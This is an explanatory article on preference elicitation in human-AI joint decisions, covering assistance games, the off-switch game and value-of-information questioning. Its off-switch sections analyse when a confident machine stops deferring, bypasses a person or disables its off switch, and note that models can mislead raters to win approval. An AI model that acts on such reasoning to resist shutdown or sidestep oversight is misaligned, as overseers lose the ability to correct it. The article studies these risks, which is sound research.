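# How AI Systems Can Elicit and Use Human Preferences in Joint Decisions

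## What a person and an AI system each bring to a shared decision

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions, making proposals and noting the reaction, or observing what the person chooses. Economists, psychologists and market researchers worked on it for decades with questionnaires and structured interviews. It has become a practical problem in artificial intelligence because people now bring whole decisions to AI systems, such as which flights to book for a family, how to divide next week's shifts, or where to spend a day in an unfamiliar city. In such joint decisions, the system usually has more information about the options and can compare thousands of them in seconds, but only the person knows what he or she wants from them.

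Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce fluent answers to almost any request. A system that also takes actions, such as searching a database, booking a ticket or editing a file, is called an agent.

### The factual question and the evaluative question

Any choice between options contains a factual question (what will happen under each option) and an evaluative one (how good that would be for the person). Decision theory keeps the two apart. Let $P(o \mid a)$ be the probability that option $a$ leads to outcome $o$, and let $R(o)$ be a number for how good $o$ is for the person. The worth of the option is then

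$$V(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, R(o),$$

and the best option is the one with the highest $V$. The rule $R$, which gives each outcome its number, is the reward function.

Suppose a traveller can fly direct for €420, or change planes for €260 with a one in ten chance of missing the connection and arriving the next morning. Airline records supply the prices and the chance of a missed connection. If arriving late is as bad for this traveller as losing $L$ euros, the direct flight costs 420 and the other costs 260 + 0.1$L$ on average, so changing planes is better whenever $L$ is below 1,600. $L$ might be 100 for someone starting a two-week beach holiday, but it is far above 1,600 for someone whose sister is getting married that morning. Better punctuality records would move the threshold a little but would not reveal $L$.

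What other travellers pay to avoid delays gives a reasonable first guess at $L$, but it describes an average customer. This traveller's own past bookings give a better guess, though they were made before there was a wedding to attend. Inferring preferences from past choices is also a form of elicitation, and it works only as far as the old circumstances resemble the new ones.

The two questions also don't divide exactly between machine and person, because people hold facts as well. A dispatcher may know that one driver has to be back by ten when no record shows it. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that language models' first plans were unworkable on 58–98% of tasks when facts of this sort were missing, compared with 5–28% when the models had them all from the start.

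A preference here is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, such as an aisle seat above a window seat, or arriving on time above saving €160. Some preferences are firm, some the person would give up for something better, and some form only when the person sees a particular option. A value is a more general standard, such as thrift or fairness, that a person gives as a reason for preferences. The traveller may value both thrift and family loyalty, which favour different flights. A reward function contains more information than a ranking because it also records how strongly the person feels. Nearly everyone prefers to arrive on time, but the choice of flight depended on how strongly the traveller preferred it.

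People rarely state all this when they ask for help. A request is underspecified when it leaves out something that the right decision depends on. "Book me a flight to New York" gives the goal but omits the date, the budget and whether layovers are acceptable. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, distinguishes requests that lack preferences (such as format, depth or intended audience) from requests that lack proper names or limits of scope, such as a period or a place. A short request is not necessarily underspecified, because the details it omits may not affect the decision.

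Developers usually train language models on human judgements by having people compare or rate a model's answers, training a second model to predict those ratings, and adjusting the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. The first model learns general habits, such as how long to make an answer, how polite to be and how readily to ask a question back. This training can supply a sensible default and could in principle teach a model to ask good questions, but it cannot supply a particular user's answers, because it happens before the conversation begins and pools the judgements of many raters. It also tends to reward carrying out a single instruction well more than working something out over many turns. *AcCoRD* (2026) notes this weakness and presents a shopping and travel test in which the best model met all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time.

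### Three decisions that need two parties

To study joint decisions experimentally, researchers need a setting in which neither side can decide well alone and in which they can compute how good the final decision was. Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, built three. They treat the world as a network of items that one might choose, such as restaurants or flights, with links between them, such as travel times. A decision $W'$ is a selection of items $v$ and links $e$, and its reward is a sum:

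$$R_\theta(W') = \sum_{v \in W'} \theta^{\top}\phi(v) + \sum_{e \in W'} \theta^{\top}\phi(e).$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features of an item or link (price, outdoor seating, distance), and the preference vector $\theta$ lists how much the user cares about each feature, with negative numbers for things to avoid. The product $\theta^{\top}\phi$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In the clearest of the three tasks, the assistant knows $\phi$ and the user knows $\theta$, so the factual question falls to the assistant and the evaluative question to the user.

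The full objective also accounts for communication. It is to maximise $R_\theta(W') - \sum_t C(m_t)$, where $C(m_t)$ is the time or effort taken by the message sent at step $t$. An assistant that read out its whole database, or asked the user about every feature in it, might find the best plan and still do badly by this measure. In the experiments, the researchers reported dialogue length alongside the score instead of subtracting it.

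The clearest example is the task of planning a visit to a city. The assistant has a database of sites with their prices, locations and amenities, and must propose three. The user has ten preferences, written as plain phrases without numbers, and can only accept or reject the assistant's proposals. The user sees an itemised score for each proposal. The researchers included this because people often know how they feel about a concrete plan even when they could not have listed their preferences beforehand.

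In one of the sample games, the user didn't mention a preference for short distances, which was last on their list, and the assistant's plan lost 19 points for travel. The user had asked for live music, good views, places suitable for children, a budget of 30 dollars and a stop at a venue called Mad Seoul. The assistant eventually proposed Mad Seoul and two parks. The three sites scored 1, −3 and 7 points, the visit to Mad Seoul added 9 more because the user had asked for it, and going over budget subtracted 1. Travelling 0.8 miles and then 1.1 miles subtracted 8 and 11 points, which brought the total to −6.

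In the second task, mediation, the assistant arranges flights for friends who live in different cities and want to arrive at about the same time. The set-up allows any number of travellers, but the experiments used two, who could communicate only through the assistant. The assistant sees both travellers' work calendars and thirty possible flights for each, which makes 900 combinations. It does not see their private appointments or how much any meeting matters to them. The score is lower when the tickets cost more, when the two arrivals are further apart, and when the travellers have to miss more important commitments.

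In the remaining task, assignment, two players act as conference organisers and match eight reviewers to eight papers. A table of 64 numbers records how well each reviewer suits each paper. Each player sees any given number with a probability of 0.4, so on average 36% of the table is hidden from both. The software multiplies each player's numbers by a different secret constant, so players can usefully share comparisons such as "Alice is much better than Bob for this paper", but not raw scores. The researchers kept only games in which pooling the two players' knowledge would raise the best possible result at least a quarter above what either could reach alone. The task contains no evaluative question and both players hold the same kind of information, so it tests whether partners can combine what they know and compute with it.

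The researchers first had people play all the roles, in 409 dialogues. Scores run from 0 to 1, but the calculation depends on the task. In assignment, the score is the value of the players' matching divided by the value of the best matching possible given their pooled knowledge. In planning, it is the itinerary's position on a scale from the worst possible itinerary to the best.

| Task | Human score | Messages | Words | Time |
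|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | about 90% | 18 | 169 | 8 min 9 s |
| Planning | about 90% | 9 | 142 | 10 min 56 s |
| Mediation | close to 100% | 11 | 119 | 7 min 15 s |

People got close to the best available decision in seven to eleven minutes on average. Some users volunteered what mattered to them, and some assistants asked pointed questions to find out. Some pairs built up a plan from partial proposals and backtracked when one failed. Only a minority shared everything before deciding, and their conversations were exceptionally long, even in the assignment task, where there was least to share.

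However, the researchers gave these users computer-generated preferences to act out, because scoring a decision required knowing the true $\theta$. The experiments therefore show how well an assistant can discover preferences that already exist and that the user can read off a page, whereas real users are often less sure what they prefer.

### Language models in the assistant's place

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model current in late 2022, in a version trained to follow instructions. It received one or two human dialogues as examples, and in the planning task it could search the database. Working with human users, it scored much lower than human assistants did, although the conversations were longer. The same thing happened when copies of the model played every role. In that condition, GPT-3 did clearly better than a random proposal in planning and mediation, but slightly worse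 in assignment.

A poor final decision can come from failing to learn what the user wants or from failing to work out the best plan once that is known. To tell these apart, the researchers gave GPT-3 the first half of a human dialogue, the first three quarters, or everything but the final proposal, and had it finish the conversation. In planning, its results improved as it was given more of the dialogue, so it could make some use of what people had told each other. Even with everything but the final proposal, it stayed well below the human pairs. They had asked and answered every question they needed by then, so the remaining gap came from failing to work out the best plan. In assignment, GPT-3 failed no matter how much of the dialogue it had, and in mediation the extra dialogue made no difference.

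GPT-3 also asked poor questions. It asked general ones such as "Do you have any other preferences?", whereas human assistants asked questions that would help them choose between two proposals or rule out part of the list. It sometimes ignored the answers. When a traveller said they could not fly on Friday, it carried on regardless, even after the traveller said so again. It announced one plan and then proposed another. In mediation, it sometimes made a proposal after hearing from only one of the two friends.

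These scores are out of date, and language models have since largely overcome their weakness in computation. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, reports that GPT-3.5 solved none of a set of hard planning problems on which GPT-5 performs about as well as specialist planning software. A language model can also leave the arithmetic to other programs. The agents in *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) translate what a decision-maker tells them into constraints and objectives, then use an optimisation solver to find the plan.

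Progress on exchanging information through conversation has been slower. In the shopping tests of *Beyond expert users* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received the user's preferences in full, but none of the five models tested matched its own full-information score when it had to learn the preferences by talking to the user. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the information for a decision between copies of the same model, much as in the assignment task. Two copies of GPT-5.1 designing a menu from numerical data reached 96% of the best possible reward, against 97% for a single copy that saw everything. When the guests' tastes were described in ordinary language, the pair reached 56% and the single copy 91%. The researchers had switched off the models' internal reasoning, which may have widened the gap.

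People did better than AI models in the one recent comparison that had people act as the assistant. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well assistants could work out which of fifteen similar tasks a user had in mind. Human assistants succeeded 48% of the time, more than any model in the same setting. On the vaguest requests, models averaged between 22% and 32% depending on the type of task, and some stopped asking questions after one or two turns. The same models could often do the task well once someone told them what it was.

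To close this gap, an assistant has to assign a probability to each thing the person might want, so that it can identify what is still uncertain. It has to judge whether a question is worth the person's time, ask it, and revise the plan based on the answer, which GPT-3 often failed to do even when the answer was clear. If the person dislikes a proposal that the system rates highly, the two need to exchange reasons, since either may have missed information that the other has. If the system books the flights itself, the person needs a way to review each booking beforehand and to stop or reverse it.

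## Treating the person's wishes as unknown

Programmers usually give a machine a fixed objective, and this causes problems if the objective is slightly wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for each bit of dirt it picks up can score highest by dumping the dirt on the floor and picking it up again. The assistance game is a mathematical model in which the machine instead has to get the best result for the person, as measured by the person's own reward function, which the machine doesn't know at the start.

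*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard form of the model. In inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, a machine watches someone act and works out which reward function would make those actions sensible. Watching is a slow way to learn, because someone making coffee efficiently doesn't stop to explain the steps or show where the spare beans are. In the cooperative version both parties act, so the person can teach the machine and answer its questions.

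### Players, rewards and beliefs

The game has two players, a person $H$ and a machine $M$. At each step $t$, both see the state $s_t$, a description of the situation such as the flights still on sale and the tickets already in the basket. The person takes an action $a^H_t$ and the machine an action $a^M_t$, and a rule gives the probability of each possible next state. Both then receive the same reward, $R(s_t, a^H_t, a^M_t; \theta)$. The symbol $\theta$ again stands for the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The players try to maximise the total reward they can expect,

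$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^M_t; \theta)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that raters sometimes approve an answer that only looks good, so a model trained on their ratings can gain by misleading them. In an assistance game, the person and the machine share a reward that depends on $\theta$, so approval alone does not increase it. The person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn, without the designer adding either as a separate goal.

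The machine has a belief $b(\theta)$ instead of $\theta$ itself. This belief gives a probability to each set of preferences the person might have, and it starts from a prior based, for example, on what other customers wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can do as well as possible even if the machine's choices depend only on the current state and the current belief.

The belief changes by Bayes' rule. If the person does or says $a$ in state $s$, the new belief is

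$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\pi(a \mid s, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\pi(a \mid s, \theta')}.$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$ is a model of the person. It gives the probability that someone with preferences $\theta$ would do or say $a$ in situation $s$. Preferences that made the observed behaviour likely become more probable, and the others become less probable.

For the traveller in the earlier example, changing planes beats the direct flight only if arriving late is less bad than losing €1,600. Suppose the machine, going by past customers, assigns a probability of 0.8 to an ordinary holiday, on which arriving late would be as bad as losing €100, and 0.2 to a family occasion, for which it would be as bad as losing €5,000. In expectation, arriving late is then as bad as losing 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 5,000 = €1,080. This is less than €1,600, which favours changing planes.

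The traveller now writes, "I'd like to be there by Saturday evening." Suppose that 70% of people flying to a family occasion would write this, and 10% of holidaymakers. The new probability of a family occasion is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.14}{0.22} \approx 0.64.$$

The expected cost of arriving late rises to about €3,200, and the direct flight becomes the better choice. A single remark changes the decision, even though the traveller's reason for flying is still far from certain.

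A person who knows that the machine is learning from their choices may do better to act differently than they would alone. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and then a machine make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The person makes two items in any mix, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Someone with $\theta = 0.49$ slightly prefers staples and, working alone, would make two of them, worth 1.02. The machine would infer a general preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the machine infers that the two matter about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the machine's.

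### The off-switch game

The same reasoning applies to whether a machine will let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a small assistance game in which the machine has three choices. It can act at once, which represents any way of bypassing the person. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, by proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the switch.

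Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. A person who always judges correctly would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to that person is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person errs 20% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, still the best option. But if the machine is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, acting at once is better than deferring to a person who errs 20% of the time.

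| Choice | 60% sure of +10 | 99% sure of +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 9.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to someone who never errs | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to someone who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.88 |

With the fallible person, deferring is best when the machine's probability that the action is good is between 1/3 and 8/9. The machine does better to do nothing when the probability is lower, and to act without asking when it is higher. A machine that is 99% sure the action is good would still defer to someone who errs less than about 2% of the time.

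To put this generally, let $U$ be the worth of the action to the person and $\pi(U)$ the probability that the person allows it. The advantage of deferring over the machine's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine gives some probability to both kinds. If the machine is certain of $U$, deferring is optimal only when the person never makes the wrong choice.

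For people who do make mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the case in which the machine's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

The slope $\pi'(U)$ is large when the person becomes much more likely to allow an action as the action gets better, so it measures how well their decisions follow their interests. $C$ is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Deferring is therefore useful when the machine is uncertain and the person judges well. By contrast, when a driverless car takes a toddler to nursery school, the right action is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of it, so the toddler should not have an off switch.

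In the researchers' calculations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and this loss grew with the number of actions available. Designers therefore cannot solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible.

### A machine that infers what to build

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only for toy problems, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues created an assistance game in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house from blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, but only the person can see the finished design. Both gain a point whenever either correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake. The assistant has to infer the design from what the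 person has built so far. Digging out the foundation requires very little knowledge of the design, whereas adding the final decorations requires a lot.

A standard method of learning by trial and error failed at this. Most blocks the untrained assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. The researchers' method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network uses the history of both players' moves to estimate the probability of each block type at each position, which amounts to a belief about $\theta$. It also predicts the person's next move. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, then uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations and choose a promising move.

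The researchers first tested the assistant with a simulated builder. Working alone, the builder placed or removed blocks 245 times and completed 90% of the house. With AssistanceZero, the builder needed 179 such actions and the pair completed 93%, with the assistant doing about a quarter of that work. Another assistant was trained to imitate an expert human helper, in roughly the way that developers first train chatbots on example answers. It saved the builder only four actions.

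Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. It impressed participants by learning from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break others that were wrong for the same reason.

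Only sixteen people took part, and they had a transparent blueprint of the house to follow, so they never had to work out what they wanted. The comparison also left out the later stage of chatbot training that uses human ratings, because single moves in Minecraft are hard to rate. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose as future work an assistance game in which the actions are chat messages, one model plays a user whose task is hidden from the assistant, and another judges whether the task was done.

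### Goals written in ordinary language

The Minecraft designs form a huge but well-defined set, whereas nobody could list in advance everything a shopper might want from a cake. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the single $\theta$ with a set of goals written in ordinary language, which can grow, shrink or change as the person's preferences do. The set might begin with "buy cake ingredients" and later include "vanilla cake for 12" and "no dairy".

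Exact Bayesian updating is impossible over such an open-ended set. An earlier version of the work, *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), stayed closer to Bayes' rule. It had a language model role-play a person with a given goal to estimate how likely that person was to say what the user had said. Such estimates can be unreliable because the probability a model assigns to a sentence often shifts with typing errors or the sentence's length, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues note in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026).

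In the later version, a language model proposes several lists of goals after each exchange and removes the implausible ones. It then compares pairs of the remaining lists and picks the one that fits the conversation better. A clear win earns a list two points, and a clear loss adds two to its loss count. With $w$ winning points and $l$ losing points, the estimated win rate is

$$\frac{w+1}{w+l+2}.$$

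The program acts on a list only when this rate is at least 85% and the estimate is reasonably precise. Three clear wins without a loss are enough, because they give a rate of 7/8, or 87.5%. A list with one clear loss needs eight wins. The program asks further questions about lists that fall short.

Ma and colleagues tested the program on shopping, household robot and programming tasks, with a language model playing the user from a written profile. One profile described a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy whose favourite cake was lemon drizzle. Human raters scored the shopping baskets from two variants of the program at 75% and 77% on average, against 65% for an assistant that had the whole conversation but kept no list of goals. The robot's actions scored 63% and 62%, against 44%. Most of the other results rely on language models as judges, and the differences in their scores did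 not always match those in human scores. On the robot task, a model scored one variant 28 points above the other, but the human raters scored them almost the same.

A smaller test with thirty multiple-choice questions shows that the difficulty lies in generating the right candidate. When the right answer was among the candidates, the pairwise comparisons found it every time, while asking a model for the likeliest candidate worked 59–63% of the time. When a model had to write the candidates itself, every method succeeded only about a third of the time. Bayes' rule has the same limitation, because a possibility that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the person says.

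### If the model of the person is wrong

What the machine infers depends on $\pi$, its model of how people with given preferences behave. If holidaymakers were as likely as wedding guests to ask for a Saturday arrival, the machine would have learned nothing from the traveller's remark. Researchers often assume that people choose well but with some random error, so that the probability of a choice $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$. Choices are random when $\beta = 0$ and approach the best possible choice as $\beta$ grows.

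People also make systematic mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people misjudge high and low probabilities and react to how a choice is worded. A machine cannot easily learn these biases from behaviour alone, because it does not observe the person's preferences separately. The same actions could come from someone who pursues a goal competently or from someone who wants the opposite and gets everything wrong.

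The Minecraft experiments show how much the choice of human model matters. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders. The two that had learned purely to maximise reward finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Assistants trained with these two builders performed worst. Builders trained only to imitate people predicted individual moves well, but their small errors accumulated and they worked too slowly. The best assistants were trained with builders that combined imitation with planning. The imitation data came from only 18 recorded sessions with five people, so a modest amount of real behaviour can help a lot, at least when everyone is trying to copy a blueprint.

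*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve assistance games that does not require assuming the person is perfectly rational. Designers can therefore use a better model of the person, but they still have to find one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest treating many errors as the result of limited time and attention. A machine could then infer what someone was trying to do from a plan that failed, and give more weight to choices the person made after long thought.

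### When the machine becomes sure

In the off-switch example, the machine stopped deferring to a fallible person once it was sure enough. This should be expected in a long collaboration, because each answer tends to make the machine less uncertain about what the person wants. AI safety researchers call this problem "fully updated deference". Once the machine has learned all it can from people, uncertainty about their preferences no longer gives it a reason to let them overrule it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result when the person first communicates a preference and the machine estimates the reward from it. If the person is imperfectly rational, the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it remains uncertain about the reward.

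By the model's standard, the machine loses nothing by acting without deferring if its confidence is justified. When the action is good 99% of the time, deferring to the person who errs 20% of the time would lower the average result by 1.82 points. But if the machine is 99% sure in cases where the action is good only 60% of the time, it acts at once and loses 2 points on average, when deferring would have gained 3.2. Ryan Carey argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that programming mistakes can lead to this kind of failure. If the reward functions that the machine considers do not include the right one, it may have no incentive to obey a command to shut down.

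Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct, and conclude that designers must represent its uncertainty accurately. They note that even a machine that knows someone's preferences exactly can lack a fact the person has, and so choose something the person knows to be disastrous. That possibility gives the machine another reason to defer, but only if its probabilities allow for the missing fact. They also warn that a machine with another source of information about the person's preferences might disable its off switch, consult that source and decide for itself. The incentive to defer is therefore only as reliable as the machine's probabilities. A fixed requirement to wait for approval does not depend on those probabilities, which is a reason to impose one even on a machine designed to be uncertain.

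### If one number cannot express what matters

Even a machine with a perfect model of human behaviour would be trying to infer a reward function, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a reward function can always represent people's values. They give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may rank neither option above the other without considering them equally good. If the options were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country would decide the choice, but often it would not.

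A reward function has to rank one of two options above the other or make them equal. Adding uncertainty about $\theta$ does not help, because every possible $\theta$ still compares the two. If the person has no such ranking, the machine would treat it as a fact it had yet to discover, and might keep asking a question the person has no answer to.

A ranking also leaves out the reasons behind it. Two people may both take the train, one to save money and the other to protect the climate, and only the first will switch when a cheap flight appears. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in stages. The person first judges the options by each value separately, then weighs these judgements against each other where possible, and finally chooses, perhaps with some options still unranked.

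Reward functions that add up points step by step have difficulty with promises. Whether an action keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier, so a designer has to anticipate this and record the promise in the state. A function that scores whole histories avoids the problem, but so many such functions would fit the same behaviour that a machine could hardly learn the right one. Alternatives include scoring each value separately or using a range instead of a single number.

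These objections are weaker for narrow decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, and a traveller can usually say roughly how much they would pay to avoid a delay. Tan Zhi-Xuan also co-authored the assistance game by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, which uses a numerical reward to handle ambiguous requests. Ma and colleagues write goals in ordinary language, which keeps them readable but does not settle how to weigh them. Their formal reward is the number of goals satisfied, so avoiding an allergen adds no more to it than finding a favourite brand. For a choice like the one between the two countries, a machine could work out how each option would affect the person's income and freedom, and let the person rank them.

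## Deciding whether to ask, and what to ask

A machine in an assistance game gains by learning what the person wants, but each question takes up the person's time and attention. A travel assistant could ask about layovers, luggage, meals and airlines before showing any flights, or it could immediately book the flight the person most likely wants and wait to see whether they object. To decide between asking and acting, it needs to estimate how much an answer would improve the decision.

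### The value of an answer

Let $b(\theta)$ again be the machine's belief about the person's preferences, and let $U(a, \theta)$ be how good option $a$ is for someone with preferences $\theta$. If the machine acts now, the best result it can expect is

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(a, \theta).$$

If it first asks question $q$, it receives answer $y$ with probability $p(y \mid q)$, updates its belief to $b_y$, and chooses the best option for that new belief. The value of information is the expected improvement:

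$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\, V(b_y) - V(b).$$

The machine should ask if this is more than the question costs the person. Decision theorists worked out the rule in the 1960s.

Suppose a traveller asks for "the best flight to Lisbon". The assistant estimates a 0.7 probability that the traveller wants the cheapest flight and a 0.3 probability that they want the shortest. The right booking is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question reduces the value by 1. Booking the cheapest flight at once is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. After a clear answer, the assistant always books the right flight, so the value of information is 10 − 7 = 3. Asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than 7, so asking is better.

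Booking at once can be better than asking if the traveller can change a wrong booking. If a change lowers the booking's value by 2, booking at once is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 9.4, which is more than asking is worth. This is because asking lowers the value every time, whereas a change lowers it only in the 30% of cases where the guess was wrong. If a change lowers the value by 5, booking at once is worth only 8.5.

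| Choice | Expected worth |
|---|---|
| Book the cheapest flight, with no changes possible | 7 |
| Ask, then book | 9 |
| Book, and change for 2 if wrong | 9.4 |
| Book, and change for 5 if wrong | 8.5 |

The two approaches are equally good when a change costs about 3.3. Acting first therefore works better for things people can change easily, such as a draft email or a restaurant reservation, than for a non-refundable ticket or a deleted file.

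The calculation also depends on how reliable the answer is. If the traveller misread the question 20% of the time and gave the wrong answer, the assistant would book the right flight 80% of the time after asking. The answer would then be worth 1, just enough to offset the burden of asking. With an error rate of 30%, the answer would be worth nothing, because always booking the cheapest flight would do just as well.

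If a machine has accurate probabilities, the value of information is never negative before subtracting the burden of asking, because the machine can still make the choice it would have made without the information. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this, assuming that the same options remain available after the answer. The value is zero if no possible answer would change the machine's choice. It is also zero if the machine ignores the answer, as GPT-3 sometimes did when arranging flights, and the person's effort is then wasted.

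### Informative questions that change nothing

Many systems choose questions by a different measure, expected information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta) \log_2 b(\theta),$$

which is zero when the machine is certain and largest when all possibilities are equally likely. The expected information gain is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

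$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_y p(y \mid q)\, H(b_y).$$

Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount of uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Asking the traveller to choose between the cheapest and the shortest flight yields 0.88 bits. Suppose the assistant also thinks the traveller is equally likely to prefer blue or grey seats. Asking about seat colour yields 1 bit, so a system that maximises information would ask that first. But if seat colour affects neither the choice of flight nor how good the trip is, the question's value of information is zero.

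A relevant question can also provide information without affecting the decision. If the traveller answers wrongly 30% of the time, asking about price and duration still yields 0.10 bits of information, but no answer gives the assistant a reason to change the booking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that expected information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the machine's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the person's true intention. The only goal is then to become certain of that intention. This is reasonable in a guessing game, where the player has to identify one item and all mistakes are equally bad, but it fits flight booking poorly because some details of a flight matter much more than others.

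A common alternative is to keep asking until the system reaches a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%. This doesn't account for the stakes, so the threshold has to be reset for different tasks. A 10% chance of error may be acceptable when choosing a seat but not when making a medical diagnosis.

### Putting numbers into the formula

In most conversations, nobody knows the probabilities or the value of each outcome. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate them. The model assigns a probability to each candidate preference and predicts how a person with that preference would answer a multiple-choice question. It then re-estimates the probabilities given each possible answer. The method computes the value of each question, subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, and either asks the best question or stops.

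The researchers tested the value-of-information method on four tasks. The model had to identify an animal from a list of 100, for 1 point, and a disease from a list of 15, for 10 points. It also had to predict which of three flights someone would prefer, given five earlier choices, and to shop online from instructions with details such as size and colour removed. The competing methods asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, stopped at a confidence threshold, or let the model choose when to stop asking. Although the researchers tuned these methods for each task, the value-of-information method matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions. With the same penalty per question, it kept asking for several more rounds than the threshold method in the medical task, because a correct diagnosis was worth so many points.

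The table shows the average results of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, when the animal and disease tasks were combined.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The method did worse at the two highest costs, and at a cost of 0.20 it would have done better by asking nothing. If the model's probabilities were accurate, this would happen only by bad luck, because the rule allows a question only when the expected gain is greater than the cost. The model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that its stated probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. Such errors do more harm at higher costs, since an unnecessary question at a cost of 0.01 makes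 little difference.

Dong and colleagues also estimate the burden of answering only roughly. They treat every question as equally burdensome, although a person can answer "Window or aisle?" much faster than "How do you feel about connecting through Frankfurt?" They acknowledge that measuring the mental effort of answering is an open problem, and argue that people should be free to decline questions and tell the system to proceed.

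### REVOIR step by step

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues extended the approach to open-ended conversation in a method called Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning (REVOIR). It needs no fixed list of questions or answers, and it accounts for corrections the user may make later.

Suppose a user asks, "When was the cathedral built?" The user could mean when construction started or when it finished. A language model writes five guesses about what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The method then divides each score by the total, so that the resulting weights add up to 1, and uses these weights as the belief.

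The model then drafts a reply and scores it against each of the five guesses. The weighted average of these scores estimates the value of replying now.

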